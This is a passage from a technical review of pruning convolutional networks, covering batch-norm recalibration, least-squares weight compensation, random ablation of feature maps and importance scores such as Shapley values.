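Saikumar and Varghese's remedy, REFLOW, is a form of batch-norm recalibration. They pass 50 batches of 128 training images (6,400 in all) through the pruned network, measure the new mean and variance of each map, and store these in place of the old ones. The surviving weights and batch normalisation's learned scale and shift stay the same.

With 80% of the weights removed, this raised the ImageNet accuracy of ResNeXt-101 from under 4.1% to 78.9%, and that of ResNet-152 from under 1% to 68.2%. The results for MobileNet, which has an accuracy of 71.96% when intact, show how the benefit changes as more weights go:

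| Weights removed | Accuracy without recalibration | Accuracy with recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 69.16% | 71.59% |
| 50% | 62.61% | 70.48% |
| 60% | 41.94% | 67.83% |
| 70% | 6.78% | 61.54% |
| 80% | 0.11% | 43.37% |

At 70% pruning, MobileNet appears almost completely destroyed, but recalibration recovers most of its accuracy. Recalibration uses no labels and trains no weights, so the pruned network must still have contained the information needed to classify these images. The remaining loss of about 10 percentage points may mean that some information is gone, or that it survives in a form the original later layers cannot use.

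REFLOW corrects the means and variances at the same time, so the results also don't show how much of the recovery comes from correcting the variances, which is what the theory of signal collapse is about. Updating only the means, or only the variances, would separate the two effects.

Recalibrating the late layers helped most. Saikumar and Varghese recalibrated a MobileNet with 80% of its weights removed, one layer at a time, and measured accuracy after each layer. When they started from the first layer, accuracy hardly improved until they reached the deeper ones. When they started from the last layer, most of the gain came early. Most of the damage need not originate in the late layers, because they receive the accumulated losses of all the layers before them, and correcting their statistics restores the scale just before the final classification. The experiment covers only MobileNet.

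Recalibration can also lower accuracy. With 40% or 50% of MobileNet's weights removed, recalibrating on small batches worked worse than not recalibrating. The old statistics are only slightly wrong at that point, so noisy new estimates can easily be worse.

A little training can add to the effect of recalibration. In *PERP*, Zimmer, Andoni and colleagues (2023) removed individual weights from a ResNet-50, then retrained only the biases and the batch normalisation scales and shifts, about 0.21% of all parameters. This recovered much of the lost ImageNet accuracy, although retraining the whole network did better when very few weights remained.

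### The right scale and the right values

Recalibration corrects the spread of a layer's sums, but it may not bring them closer to their original values. Suppose a sum is $A+B$, where $A$ comes from the surviving maps and $B$ from the removed ones, and the two parts are independent, each with mean zero and variance 0.5. Without recalibration, the layer outputs only $A$, and the mean squared error is the variance of $B$, 0.5. Recalibration multiplies $A$ by √2 to restore the variance to 1, which raises the error to 0.59.

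So recalibration can help classification even though it makes the individual sums slightly less accurate, because it keeps the signal large enough, relative to the constants, for later layers to tell images apart. When the surviving and removed parts are perfectly correlated, as in the example of the two identical maps, recalibration also corrects the sums, and the error falls to zero.

### After whole channels are removed

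Most of the evidence above concerns single weights. The main early study of whole channels is *EagleEye* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2020). They pruned MobileNet 50 times, each time removing a random number of filters from each layer, starting with those with the smallest weights. The pruned networks had very low accuracy. Fine-tuning restored much of it but changed the distribution of the weights only slightly, so they suspected that the stored batch-norm statistics were causing the low accuracy.

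Each pruned network was recalibrated with 100 batches, which took about ten seconds, and its accuracy was then compared with its accuracy after fine-tuning. The correlation between the two was 0.793 with recalibration and only 0.079 without it. When the pruned network's computation was fixed at 75%, 62.5% or 50% of the original, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.82 with recalibration and between −0.04 and 0.25 without it.

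Accuracy straight after removal is therefore a poor guide to which channels a network can do without, unless the network's statistics have been updated. But a correlation doesn't show how much accuracy recalibration restores, because networks could be ranked correctly while all staying far below their fine-tuned accuracy. Evidence on how much it restores is much scarcer for whole channels than for single weights, and the large recoveries of ResNeXt-101 and ResNet-152 may not carry over to channel removal.

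As Li, Wu and colleagues point out, fine-tuning also updates the stored statistics. Part of the accuracy recovered during fine-tuning therefore comes from this recalibration, and only the rest can come from the remaining filters learning to compensate for the deleted ones. Experiments that report accuracy only before and after fine-tuning cannot separate these effects.

Later work on removing channels treats outdated statistics as a known problem. *Soft Masking for Cost-Constrained Channel Pruning* (2022) notes that the disturbance is greatest when many channels are removed at once, and that it also affects the gradients that train the remaining channels. *LCS* (2021) avoids stored statistics by normalising each image with that image's own statistics, so that a network can change its size while in use. *Structured Channel Network Pruning with Bi-Sparse Matrix Factorization* (2026) routinely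 recalibrates the statistics after deleting channels and before fine-tuning.

### Rescaling before recalibration

Zhan, Chen and Hu (2026), in *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation*, tested whether it helps to rescale the activations before recalibrating. They again removed individual weights, ranking them across the whole network, so some channels lost nearly all their weights while others in the same layer lost few. They measured each channel's variance on 64 training images before and after pruning, and tried rescaling with one factor per layer and with a separate factor for each channel.

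Separate factors can become very large. If a channel's variance has fallen from 4 to 0.01, restoring it takes a factor of √(4/0.01) = 20, which mostly amplifies noise. Zhan and colleagues therefore pull the factor towards 1 when little variance remains:

$$\gamma_i=1+\frac{v_i}{v_i+\lambda}\,(\hat\gamma_i-1)$$

Here $\hat\gamma_i$ is the full correction, $v_i$ is the channel's variance after pruning, and $\lambda$ is the median of these variances in the layer. If the median is 1, the factor of 20 becomes 1.19.

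These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 90% of the weights removed, after 20 batches of recalibration:

| | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 93.33% | 87.35% |
| No repair | 10.00% | 11.90% |
| Recalibration only | 28.04% | 38.93% |
| One factor per layer, then recalibration | 41.01% | 26.49% |
| One factor per channel, then recalibration | 55.59% | 29.62% |

Rescaling helped ResNet-50 a great deal but made VGG-16 worse. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the results differ because VGG-16 has no shortcuts that would let a signal bypass the collapsed layers.

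There is something odd about these differences, however. In both networks, batch normalisation directly follows each convolution, and complete recalibration should cancel any positive factor $a$ that comes before it. Leaving aside the small constant $\epsilon$,

$$\frac{ax-a\mu}{\sqrt{a^2\sigma^2}}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If the new statistics were exact, all three methods should give nearly the same result. A likely reason they differ is that 20 batches are too few. Batch normalisation usually updates its statistics with a running average that gives each new batch a weight of 0.1, so 12% (0.9²⁰) of the starting value remains after 20 batches. Rescaling would then matter because it changes how far the true variance is from that starting value. A plain average over all batches, which *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) uses for pruned intrusion detectors, avoids this problem. Zhan and colleagues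 did find that the methods came closer together with more batches, so their results may reflect how quickly recalibration works more than how much a pruned network can recover.

They also describe the single factor per layer as REFLOW's method, but Saikumar and Varghese define REFLOW as re-estimating the batch-norm statistics, which the table lists as "recalibration only".

Zhan and colleagues also removed two of every four weights in a regular pattern, which is closer to structured pruning but still keeps every channel. Recalibration alone then raised ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 13.55% to 82.28%.

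### Zero or the mean?

In an ablation, the removed map must be replaced with some value, such as zero or the map's mean. Of all constants, the mean has the lowest average squared distance from the true values. It also keeps the next layer's average sum the same, so batch normalisation's stored mean stays correct. But the variance of that sum falls equally with either value, since any constant has a variance of zero.

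Morcos and colleagues found the opposite. As they removed more maps from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell considerably faster when they replaced each map with its mean than with zero. They did not explain why, but they used zero in all their other experiments.

One possible reason is that many maps are usually inactive. Take a map that is 0 for nine images out of ten and 10 for the other one. Its mean is 1, a value it never has. Replacing the map with 0 changes the next layer's input for only one of the ten images, while replacing it with 1 changes the input for all ten. The average squared error is still lower with the mean (9 compared with 10), but accuracy depends on how many images are misclassified, and many small errors could cause more misclassifications than a few large ones.

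The result may also be partly due to how they calculated the mean. They used a separate mean for each position in the map, so the replacement was a faint fixed pattern instead of a uniform value.

Recalibrating the batch normalisation statistics would make the choice between replacing a map with zero and replacing it with its mean much less important. A map with the same value everywhere adds a constant to each of the next layer's sums, except near the borders, where the zeros around the image change the result. If batch normalisation directly follows the next convolution, subtracting the recalibrated mean removes that constant, so zero and a uniform mean should give almost the same result. The comparison by Morcos and colleagues would be worth repeating with recalibrated statistics.

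Another option is to choose the constant that gives the lowest loss. On the images used to choose it, this constant does at least as well as zero or the mean, since both are among the candidates. Any remaining damage would come from the map no longer responding to the image, rather than from a poor choice of constant.

### Refitting the next layer

A constant is the same for every image, but the surviving maps can often predict part of what a removed map would have contributed. Least-squares compensation builds this prediction into the next layer's weights. Let $x_K$ be the kept features and $x_R$ the removed ones, with weights $W_K$ and $W_R$ in the next layer. *LoopPrune* (2026) adds a correction $\Delta$ to the kept weights so that $\Delta x_K$ comes as close as possible to the missing contribution $W_Rx_R$:

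$$\min_\Delta\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W_Rx_R-\Delta x_K\rVert_2^2$$

The solution is

$$\Delta=W_R\,\mathbb{E}[x_Rx_K^\top]\,\big(\mathbb{E}[x_Kx_K^\top]\big)^{-1}$$

usually with a small number added to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it, for stability. This takes no gradient descent. *COEC* (2026), which uses the same kind of objective to prune language models, points out that it depends only on averages of products between features, and a single pass over some sample data is enough to collect these.

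*CORP* (2026) also includes a constant, predicting the removed features as $Bx_K+c$. It then adds $W_RB$ to the kept weights and $W_Rc$ to the bias. If $B$ is zero, the best $c$ is the mean of the removed features, so replacing a map with its mean is the simplest case of this method.

For example, suppose the next layer adds two maps. The kept map has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, the removed map has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2, and their covariance is 2. Replacing the removed map with zero gives an average squared error of 2 + 3² = 11. Replacing it with its mean reduces the error to 2. The best linear prediction of the removed map is half the kept map plus 2, so the next layer should multiply the kept map by 1.5 and add 2, which reduces the error to 1.

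With larger kernels, the same method works if the kept maps predict the removed map at each position. For each kept map, the correction multiplies the removed map's kernel in the next layer by the appropriate entry of $B$ and adds the result to the kept map's kernel. Only the borders need separate treatment.

The error that remains after the best linear compensation is

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(W_R\,\Sigma_{R|K}\,W_R^\top\big),\qquad \Sigma_{R|K}=\Sigma_{RR}-\Sigma_{RK}\Sigma_{KK}^{-1}\Sigma_{KR}$$

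where the matrices $\Sigma$ are covariances within and between the two groups of features. $\Sigma_{R|K}$ is the part of the removed features that the kept ones cannot predict linearly. As *CORP* shows, removal costs the next layer nothing if its weights ignore that part. This comes closer than recalibration to separating missing information from a correctable mismatch, though only for linear predictions and one layer at a time.

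An earlier approach to channel pruning, described in *GRAIL* (2026), already removed a layer's input channels step by step and refitted the remaining weights by least squares. *GRAIL* itself applies one linear correction after pruning, whichever method chose the channels. It does this in vision and language models, and also when similar units are merged instead of deleted. *LoopPrune* extends compensation to image generators that use the same layers several times in a row, by pooling the data from all the passes.

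Experiments on language models give strong evidence that matching each layer's old output can undo much of the damage from pruning. Zimmer and colleagues removed half the weights of OPT-2.7B by magnitude. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, rose from 12.5 to 265. Adjusting each layer separately to match its old output reduced perplexity to 15.2. They used gradient descent instead of the direct solution and removed individual weights, so the result is only indirect evidence about feature maps.

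Least squares doesn't fully restore the scale. In the example above, the sum of the two maps had a variance of 10, which fell to 4 after removal and rose to 9 after compensation. Compensation can't recover the part of the removed map that the remaining map doesn't predict, so the variance stays too low unless the prediction is perfect, and the shortfall can again build up over many layers. This may be why Saikumar and Varghese still found some drop in variance in the deeper layers of MobileNet after using CHITA, a pruning method that adjusts the surviving weights to limit the increase in the loss. With 80% of the weights removed, CHITA reached an accuracy of 29.78%, while simple magnitude pruning followed by recalibration reached 43.37%. For a network with batch normalisation, it therefore makes sense to recalibrate even after refitting the weights.

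## How fast does performance fall when maps are removed at random?

Random removal needs no importance score, so it is the baseline for judging any method of ranking maps. How fast performance falls depends heavily on what the network learned in training and on whether anything after the removal can adapt to the missing maps.

### True labels and shuffled ones

Morcos and colleagues zeroed whole feature maps in the last three layers of two convolutional networks, an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In the CIFAR-10 network, each of these layers has 512 maps, so its ablation curve covers 1,536 maps. They also ablated all the units of a small network without convolutions, trained on MNIST handwritten digits. Each curve is the average of ten random ablation orders.

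They trained several versions of each network, some with the correct labels and others with a given share of the labels shuffled among the images. A shuffled label is unrelated to its image, so a network can get it right only by memorising that image. Such a network by definition cannot do well on new images, so the curves show accuracy on the training images, where every version started at close to 100%.

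The networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner as maps were removed. However, a network trained with more shuffled labels was sometimes less fragile than one trained with fewer.

Morcos and colleagues had expected random removal to harm memorising networks more. Storing a separate answer for each image takes more information than storing a rule that covers many images, so a memorising network should use more of its capacity, and a random removal is then more likely to hit a unit it depends on. If two networks each have a layer of 100 units, and the first depends on 10 of them and the second on 50, removing five units at random has a 58% chance of missing every important unit in the first network and a 3% chance in the second.

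This argument is incomplete, because a network can depend on 50 units and still be robust if they duplicate one another. Another possible explanation is that a network trained to give similar photographs unrelated labels may separate them by only a small margin, so any disturbance would cause errors, however few units the network uses. Morcos and colleagues also added random noise to all units at once, in proportion to each unit's usual variance, and performance again fell more in the networks trained on shuffled labels. The effect is therefore not specific to silencing single maps, but this result would be expected under either explanation.

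### Networks that differ only in how well they generalise

Shuffled labels force a network to memorise, so Morcos and colleagues also tested whether the link holds without them. They trained 200 networks with the same architecture on the unmodified CIFAR-10 data, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate. The five that generalised best withstood random ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

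The 200 networks fell into separate clusters, one robust and one fragile, so the area under the ablation curve didn't decline smoothly as generalisation got worse. There was a weaker trend inside the clusters. Morcos and colleagues suspect that training may have arrived at a few distinct kinds of solution. Much of any correlation across all 200 would then come from the gap between the clusters.

In another test they trained 192 networks with 96 combinations of training settings. The rank correlation between the area under the curve and test accuracy was 0.914. They then drew 48 of the settings at random, many times over, and picked the one with the largest area:

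| The chosen setting was among | Using the ablation curve | By pure chance |
|---|---|---|
| the best 1 of 48 | 13% | 2% |
| the best 5 | 83% | 10% |
| the best 10 | 98% | 21% |

The chosen network was on average only one percentage point less accurate than the best available, and choosing it required no test images. As a single network trained, the area began to shrink at about the point where the test loss diverged from the training loss. The rank correlation between the area and the test loss was −0.728. This value is for the MNIST network according to the paper's text, but for a CIFAR-10 network according to the figure caption.

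Robustness to random removal predicts generalisation, at least on small datasets, but may not cause it. The learning rate varied among the 200 networks and could have affected both. Nobody made a network more robust while holding everything else fixed, and dropout, the obvious way to try, only partly works.

Some related evidence comes from removing single weights. Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, define prunability as the smallest share of weights a network can keep before its training loss rises by more than 10%. Among convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, those that could do with a smaller share generalised better. They motivate the measure with a bound on the generalisation gap, the test error minus the training error. For networks that have lost a random share $\alpha$ of their weights $w$ without much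 harm, the expected gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2+\log\frac{m}{\delta}+\log c}{2(m-1)}}$$

where $m$ is the number of training images, $c$ the number of values of $\alpha$ tried, and $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails. A larger $\alpha$ makes the bound smaller. For many large networks it is still above 100%, and therefore empty, so the case rests on the experiments. These do bear on the rival explanation above, because margins could not account for the success of prunability. But Kuhn and colleagues by default removed the smallest weights first, and they never removed whole maps.

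### Dropout and batch normalisation

Morcos and colleagues argue that training with dropout should make a network robust to random removal only up to a point. A memorising network can withstand dropout by storing the same information in several units, but training rewards only as many copies as the dropout rate requires. If a feature has four copies, a dropout rate of 30% removes all of them together less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴). A later ablation that removes 80% of the units removes all four with a probability of 41% (0.8⁴).

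They tested this on MNIST networks without convolutions, trained with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Networks lost hardly any accuracy when the fraction of units removed was no higher than their training dropout rate, whether their labels were true or shuffled. Above that rate, the networks with shuffled labels soon began to fail, while those with true labels, which had learned a general rule, held up much better and about equally well at all three dropout rates.

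Batch normalisation had a clearer effect. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks trained with it were consistently and substantially more robust than those trained without it. They did better even though their normalisation statistics were out of date, so recalculating them after each removal would probably widen the gap.

### Training a new classifier on a random subset

Performance falls much less if a new classifier is trained on the remaining maps. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, took networks pretrained on ImageNet, kept a random subset of the neurons in the layer before the output, and trained a linear probe on them for a different task. In a ResNet, each of these neurons is the average of one feature map in the last convolutional layer, so dropping a neuron amounts to dropping a map. A CIFAR-10 probe trained on 20% of ResNet-50's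 2,048 neurons in this layer came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe trained on all of them.

They call this diffused redundancy, because it hardly mattered which neurons they picked: the results varied little between random subsets of the same size. To measure it, let $T(S)$ be the accuracy of a probe trained on subset $S$, and $T(\text{all})$ the accuracy with all $n$ neurons. Then

$$DR=1-\frac{f^*}{n}$$

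where $f^*$ is the smallest subset size at which the ratio $T(S)/T(\text{all})$, averaged over random subsets, reaches a chosen tolerance $\delta$. A value of 0.9 means that a random 90% of the neurons can go. Trying every subset is impossible, so Nanda and colleagues drew five at each of a few sizes, which is why the values are so round. For $\delta=0.9$, these are the shares of neurons that have to stay:

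| Network | Neurons | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 10% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 2,048 | 5% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 5% | 20% | 20% | 5% |

The tolerance is generous. If the full layer gives an accuracy of 90%, a subset passes with 81%, which nearly doubles the errors. The shares also hide a regularity. For CIFAR-10 all four networks need between about 100 and 200 neurons, although the layers differ eightfold in size. A wide layer can apparently spare a larger share mostly because the task needs a similar number of neurons either way. (This doesn't hold nearly as well for the harder tasks.)

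How many neurons can be removed depends heavily on the task. ResNet-50 can lose 90% of its neurons when the probe classifies pet breeds, but only 20% when it classifies flowers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more neurons. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and the flower dataset has 102, while CIFAR-10 has 10 and the pet dataset has 37. But the number of classes can't fully explain the difference, because the pet task needs no more neurons than CIFAR-10 does. ImageNet contains over a hundred dog breeds, so the network may already have learned most of what the pet task requires.

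The number of neurons needed also depends on how the network was originally trained. In a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples, a random 10% of the layer's neurons has a CKA similarity of over 0.9 with the full layer, and two random subsets of that size have a similarity of about 0.8 with each other. In an ordinary ResNet-50, two subsets must each contain 20% of the neurons to be that similar. But CKA rises similarly on all four datasets, while probe accuracy differs widely between them, so a high CKA doesn't guarantee that a subset can do a given task. A likely reason is that CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the features vary most, while two kinds of flower may differ in other directions.

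Nanda and colleagues compared random subsets of neurons with principal components, the combinations of neurons that capture as much of the layer's variance as possible. Probes on the leading components did better than probes on the same number of random neurons up to about 20% of the layer's size, beyond which the two were nearly equal. A random fifth of the neurons therefore supports a probe about as well as the summary of the same size that captures the most variance.

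Random mixtures of all the neurons did clearly worse than randomly chosen neurons. This is puzzling because, if the layer varies in only a few hundred directions, a few hundred random mixtures should preserve them just as well. Part of the difference may come from how well each probe trained, since all of them used the same learning rate.

Regularising the network during its original training hardly changed the share of neurons that a probe needed. Nanda and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-50 with dropout rates from 10% to 80%, and once with a penalty on correlations between neurons. They also tested a network trained to put the most useful information in the first neurons of the layer. Neurons chosen at random from the whole layer still worked well, and the first neurons did better only when very few were kept.

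Removing neurons lowers accuracy mainly on a few classes, which the average accuracy doesn't show. With the smallest subsets of neurons, the probe gives nearly the same output for every image.

### Why the two designs disagree

An ablation leaves the later layers unchanged, whereas a probe learns new weights for the remaining features. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) constructs an example in which the results differ widely. Two identical units have activation $u$, and the next layer multiplies one by 5 and the other by −4, so together they contribute $5u-4u=u$. Removing the second unit leaves $5u$, and removing the first leaves $-4u$. Both units would therefore look vital in an ablation, although either one contains all the information in the pair. Rescaling by a positive factor could turn $5u$ back into $u$, but it could not correct the sign of $-4u$. A new probe recovers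 $u$ in either case by giving the remaining unit a weight of 1.

Casper and colleagues distinguish *prunable* units, whose removal hardly changes the output, from *redundant* units, whose activity is a linear combination of other units' activity. A unit can have one property without the other. Random ablation measures prunability, while a retrained probe comes much closer to measuring redundancy.

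In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) used a design between these two. They removed a random 25% of the filters in one layer of VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet, then retrained the network with the layers before the damage frozen, and repeated the cycle. Most of the lost accuracy came back within a single episode of retraining, even when up to 80% of the layer's filters were gone. After retraining, the deeper layers could evidently work with a small part of their usual input. However, the network was retrained after every removal, and whole layers of filters can relearn much more than a linear probe can.

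A probe's accuracy can overstate what the network learned or uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a probe can predict a property that the trained network never uses. According to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a linear probe can predict almost any smooth target from a sufficiently wide nonlinear expansion of the input, even a random one. Four hundred neurons may be wide enough for this to apply to some extent in a ten-class task. Probes on equally small subsets of an untrained network's neurons would show how much of the accuracy is due to what the network learned.

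Retraining alone may not explain the difference between the two results, because the studies also differed in other ways. Morcos and colleagues removed maps from three layers and measured accuracy on the training images, while Nanda and colleagues removed neurons from one layer and measured accuracy on new images from a new task.

### Wider layers

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, removed random neurons from the last hidden layer of residual networks without retraining. That layer had 512 neurons in the CIFAR-10 network and 1,024 in the CIFAR-100 network. Accuracy on the training images stayed at almost 100% with about 100 random neurons left for CIFAR-10 and about 200 for CIFAR-100, so roughly 80% of the layer could be removed in both cases.

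Removing neurons from the layer just before the class scores does relatively little harm. If a removal shrinks all the scores by about the same factor, the highest one usually stays the highest, and there is no later batch normalisation or ReLU to turn the change of scale into errors.

On new images the loss was larger but regular. Above the critical size, the test error of a subset of $w$ neurons followed

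$$\text{error}(w)-\text{error}_\infty\propto w^{-1/2}$$

where $\text{error}_\infty$ is the error of a group of 20 networks that decide together. Keeping four times as many neurons halves the excess error. The average of independent measurements improves at the same rate, and Doimo and colleagues conclude that the layer consists of many "clones", groups of neurons that each represent everything relevant, with some independent noise. Two further checks support them. A linear map from one such subset could reconstruct the activity of the entire layer almost perfectly, and the small errors that remained were nearly uncorrelated between neurons.

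Clones appeared only in wide networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and only once the training error had reached zero. Stopping the training early prevented them. But zero training error can't be sufficient for robustness, because the memorising networks of Morcos and colleagues also reached it and were still fragile.

Clones also did not appear in ResNet-50 on ImageNet, even after Doimo and colleagues widened its last layer to 8,192 neurons. That network still got about 8% of its training images wrong, and a random half of its neurons could not reconstruct the rest. Nanda and colleagues found that small random subsets of neurons from an ordinary ResNet-50 worked well, even when the probe's task was ImageNet itself. These results are compatible because a subset does not need to contain a complete copy of the layer for a retrained probe to reach most of the full accuracy.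 It can do so while missing many finer distinctions.

In both studies, narrow layers had little redundancy. When the layer before the output had only 8 neurons, Nanda and colleagues needed around 90% of them to come close to full accuracy. The width of the rest of the network also matters. Doimo and colleagues saw redundancy grow when they widened only the earlier layers, but saw no benefit from widening only the last layer of a network too narrow to fit its training data.

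Casper and colleagues varied the width of whole networks from a quarter to four times the standard number of units. They estimated the number of prunable units, meaning how many they could remove at random before 20% of the network's answers on test images changed. In nearly all their networks, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units, the number of redundant units, or both. For example, if 30 of 100 units are prunable and doubling the width multiplies this number by 2.5, then 75 of 200 are prunable, and the share rises from 30% to 37.5%. The number of units that aren't prunable also rises, from 70 to 125, and Casper and colleagues observed such increases too.

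In their experiments, networks trained on random labels also gained prunable and redundant units as they grew wider. This complicates the memorisation argument, because spare units don't prove that a network has learned a general rule. In wide AlexNets trained without regularisation, starting weights with a small variance led mostly to prunable units, and a larger variance led mostly to redundant ones. Two networks of equal width and similar accuracy can thus respond very differently to random ablation. Dropout, weight decay and data augmentation had only modest effects on these trends, which fits what Nanda and colleagues found for dropout. This is also compatible with Doimo and colleagues' finding that independent clones need weight decay, because being an independent clone is a stricter condition than being prunable or redundant.

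In the ablations, Casper and colleagues treated every position in a map as a separate unit. They therefore removed scattered entries rather than whole maps, which limits what we can conclude about feature maps from these figures.

More recent work uses random removal mainly as a control. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) tests methods that mark which pixels a network relied on. For each of 3,000 ImageNet images, it silences a set of channels chosen because they support the network's prediction, and compares a quality score for the marked pixels before and after. For Grad-CAM, a widely used method, the score fell to 39% of its original value in VGG-16 and to 43% in ResNet-50. Silencing the same number of random channels left the scores of all the methods at about 99.5% on average. The score doesn't measure accuracy, and the number of channels depended on the chosen set, so the result gives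 no general rate of decline. It does show that removing well-chosen channels can affect a network far more than removing the same number at random.

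## Can the least important maps be removed without loss?

A ranking of maps is useful only if removing the lowest-ranked ones does less harm than removing the same number at random. In some networks it does far less harm, and in others hardly less. Most rankings also score maps one at a time, even though a network may be able to lose any single map in a group but not the whole group.

### Five importance scores

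The cheapest score is the norm of the filter that produces the map:

$$I_i^{\text{norm}}=\lVert W_i\rVert_p$$

Here $W_i$ contains all the weights of filter $i$. Li, Kadav and colleagues used $p=1$, which gives the sum of the weights' absolute values, while $p=2$ gives the Euclidean norm. The idea is that small weights produce weak maps. Batch normalisation undermines this because it cancels any rescaling of a filter, so doubling every weight doubles the norm but leaves the map unchanged.

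Activation energy measures the map instead of the filter. It is the average, over many images, of the map's squared entries added together:

$$I_i^{\text{energy}}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_i(X)\rVert_2^2$$

Neither of these scores takes the task into account. The loss change on single ablation does, because it compares the loss $L$ with and without the map:

$$I_i^{\text{ablation}}=L(\text{without map } i)-L(\text{intact})$$

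This takes a separate pass over the data for every map. *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (Li, Adamczewski and colleagues, 2022) describes a variant that needs no labels. It compares the class probabilities of the intact network, $P_k$, with those after the ablation, $Q_k^{(i)}$, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\sum_k P_k\log(P_k/Q_k^{(i)})$. Any change in the probabilities raises this score, whether it makes the answers better or worse.

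The first-order Taylor score estimates the effect of an ablation without performing it. If $g_s$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to weight $w_s$, setting all of a filter's weights to zero changes the loss by roughly $-\sum_s g_sw_s$. The score is the square of this:

$$I_i^{\text{Taylor}}=\Big(\sum_s g_sw_s\Big)^2$$

One backward pass gives the derivatives for every filter. But the estimate is accurate only for small changes, and deleting a filter may not be one. Squaring also discards the sign, so a harmful map can get the same score as a useful one. If batch normalisation uses the statistics of the current batch, rescaling a filter has no effect on the loss, so the sum is zero for every filter (ignoring the small constant $\epsilon$). The derivatives therefore have to come from a network that uses its stored statistics.

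The fifth score, the Shapley value, comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ maps and $V(S)$ the network's performance when only the maps in $S$ are active. The value of map $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The Shapley value of map $i$ is the average rise in performance when that map is switched on, taken over all possible orders of switching the maps on one at a time. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, apply it to the filters of convolutional networks. They chose it because no other way of dividing the total performance among the maps has all three of these properties: a map that never makes a difference gets zero, two interchangeable maps get the same value, and if two performance measures are added together, each map's values add too.

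### Two identical maps

Suppose a layer has two identical maps, and the network classifies an image correctly as long as at least one is active. Let $V$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then $V$ is 1 with both maps or either one alone, and 0 with neither.

Single ablation gives each map a score of 1 − 1 = 0, so both appear worthless, but removing both lowers $V$ from 1 to 0. The Shapley value averages each map's contribution over the two orders in which the maps can be added. Each map raises $V$ from 0 to 1 if it is added first and contributes nothing if it is added second, so each has a Shapley value of one half.

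Single ablation can also overstate a neuron's importance. Ghorbani and Zou mention two neurons that help when both are present or both absent, and do harm when only one is present. If $V$ is 0.9 with both or neither and 0.5 with only one, each neuron has a single-ablation score of 0.4 and looks important, although removing both leaves $V$ unchanged. The Shapley value of each is (0.5 − 0.9)/2 + (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.

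Removing the maps with the lowest Shapley values isn't always safe, because identical maps split the credit for their shared contribution. Suppose a network has ten identical maps, and any one of them is enough to add 50 percentage points of accuracy. Each gets a value of 5 points, so they all rank below an unrelated map with a value of 6. Removing the ten lowest-ranked maps would therefore remove every copy and lower accuracy by 50 points, although removing only nine of them would not lower it at all.

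Recalculating the scores after each removal solves this problem. Once nine copies have been removed, the last one has a value of 50 points. Even single ablation then works for identical maps, since removing one of the two raises the other's score from 0 to 1. Single ablation still fails for the pair of neurons that should be removed together, because removing either one first does harm.

### The few filters that Inception-v3 needs most

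Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its mean over a set of images, and they did not retrain the network. They used half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to estimate the values and the other half to test the removals.

Removing the 10 filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20, about 0.1% of all filters, cut it to 8%, and removing the top 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. When filters were ranked by neuron conductance, a score based on gradients, twice as many had to be removed to reduce accuracy to chance.

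A few filters matter enormously, but that doesn't make the others dispensable. Removing about 10% of the filters at random was enough to break the network. The damage is much greater than Doimo and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues found for single late layers, probably because the removals here affect every layer. If each layer loses 10% of its variance, as in the calculation for signal collapse, only 1.5% remains after 40 layers. Ghorbani and Zou did not recalibrate the batch-norm statistics, so part of the damage may be correctable.

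This fragility also changes what the Shapley values measure. When filters are activated in random order, the network's performance stays close to zero until about 90% of them are active. To save time, Ghorbani and Zou count a filter's contribution as zero whenever the network performs below a threshold. A filter's value therefore depends almost entirely on what it adds to a nearly complete network.

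This greatly lowers the Shapley value of duplicate filters. Removing a filter that has no duplicate reduces accuracy whenever it is among the first 10% removed, which happens in 10% of orders. Removing a filter that has an identical twin reduces accuracy only if both are among the first 10% and the twin is removed first, which happens in about 0.5% of orders. If the loss of accuracy is the same in both cases, the duplicate gets about a twentieth of the unique filter's value, not half. In a network this fragile, the Shapley value therefore underrates duplicates almost as much as single ablation does.

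### What happens at the bottom of the ranking

SqueezeNet is the only network for which Ghorbani and Zou report the effect of removing the lowest-valued filters. They trained this small network, which has 2,976 filters, to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities. One version trained without dropout reached 98.0% accuracy, and another trained with dropout that silenced half the filters at each training step reached 95.0%.

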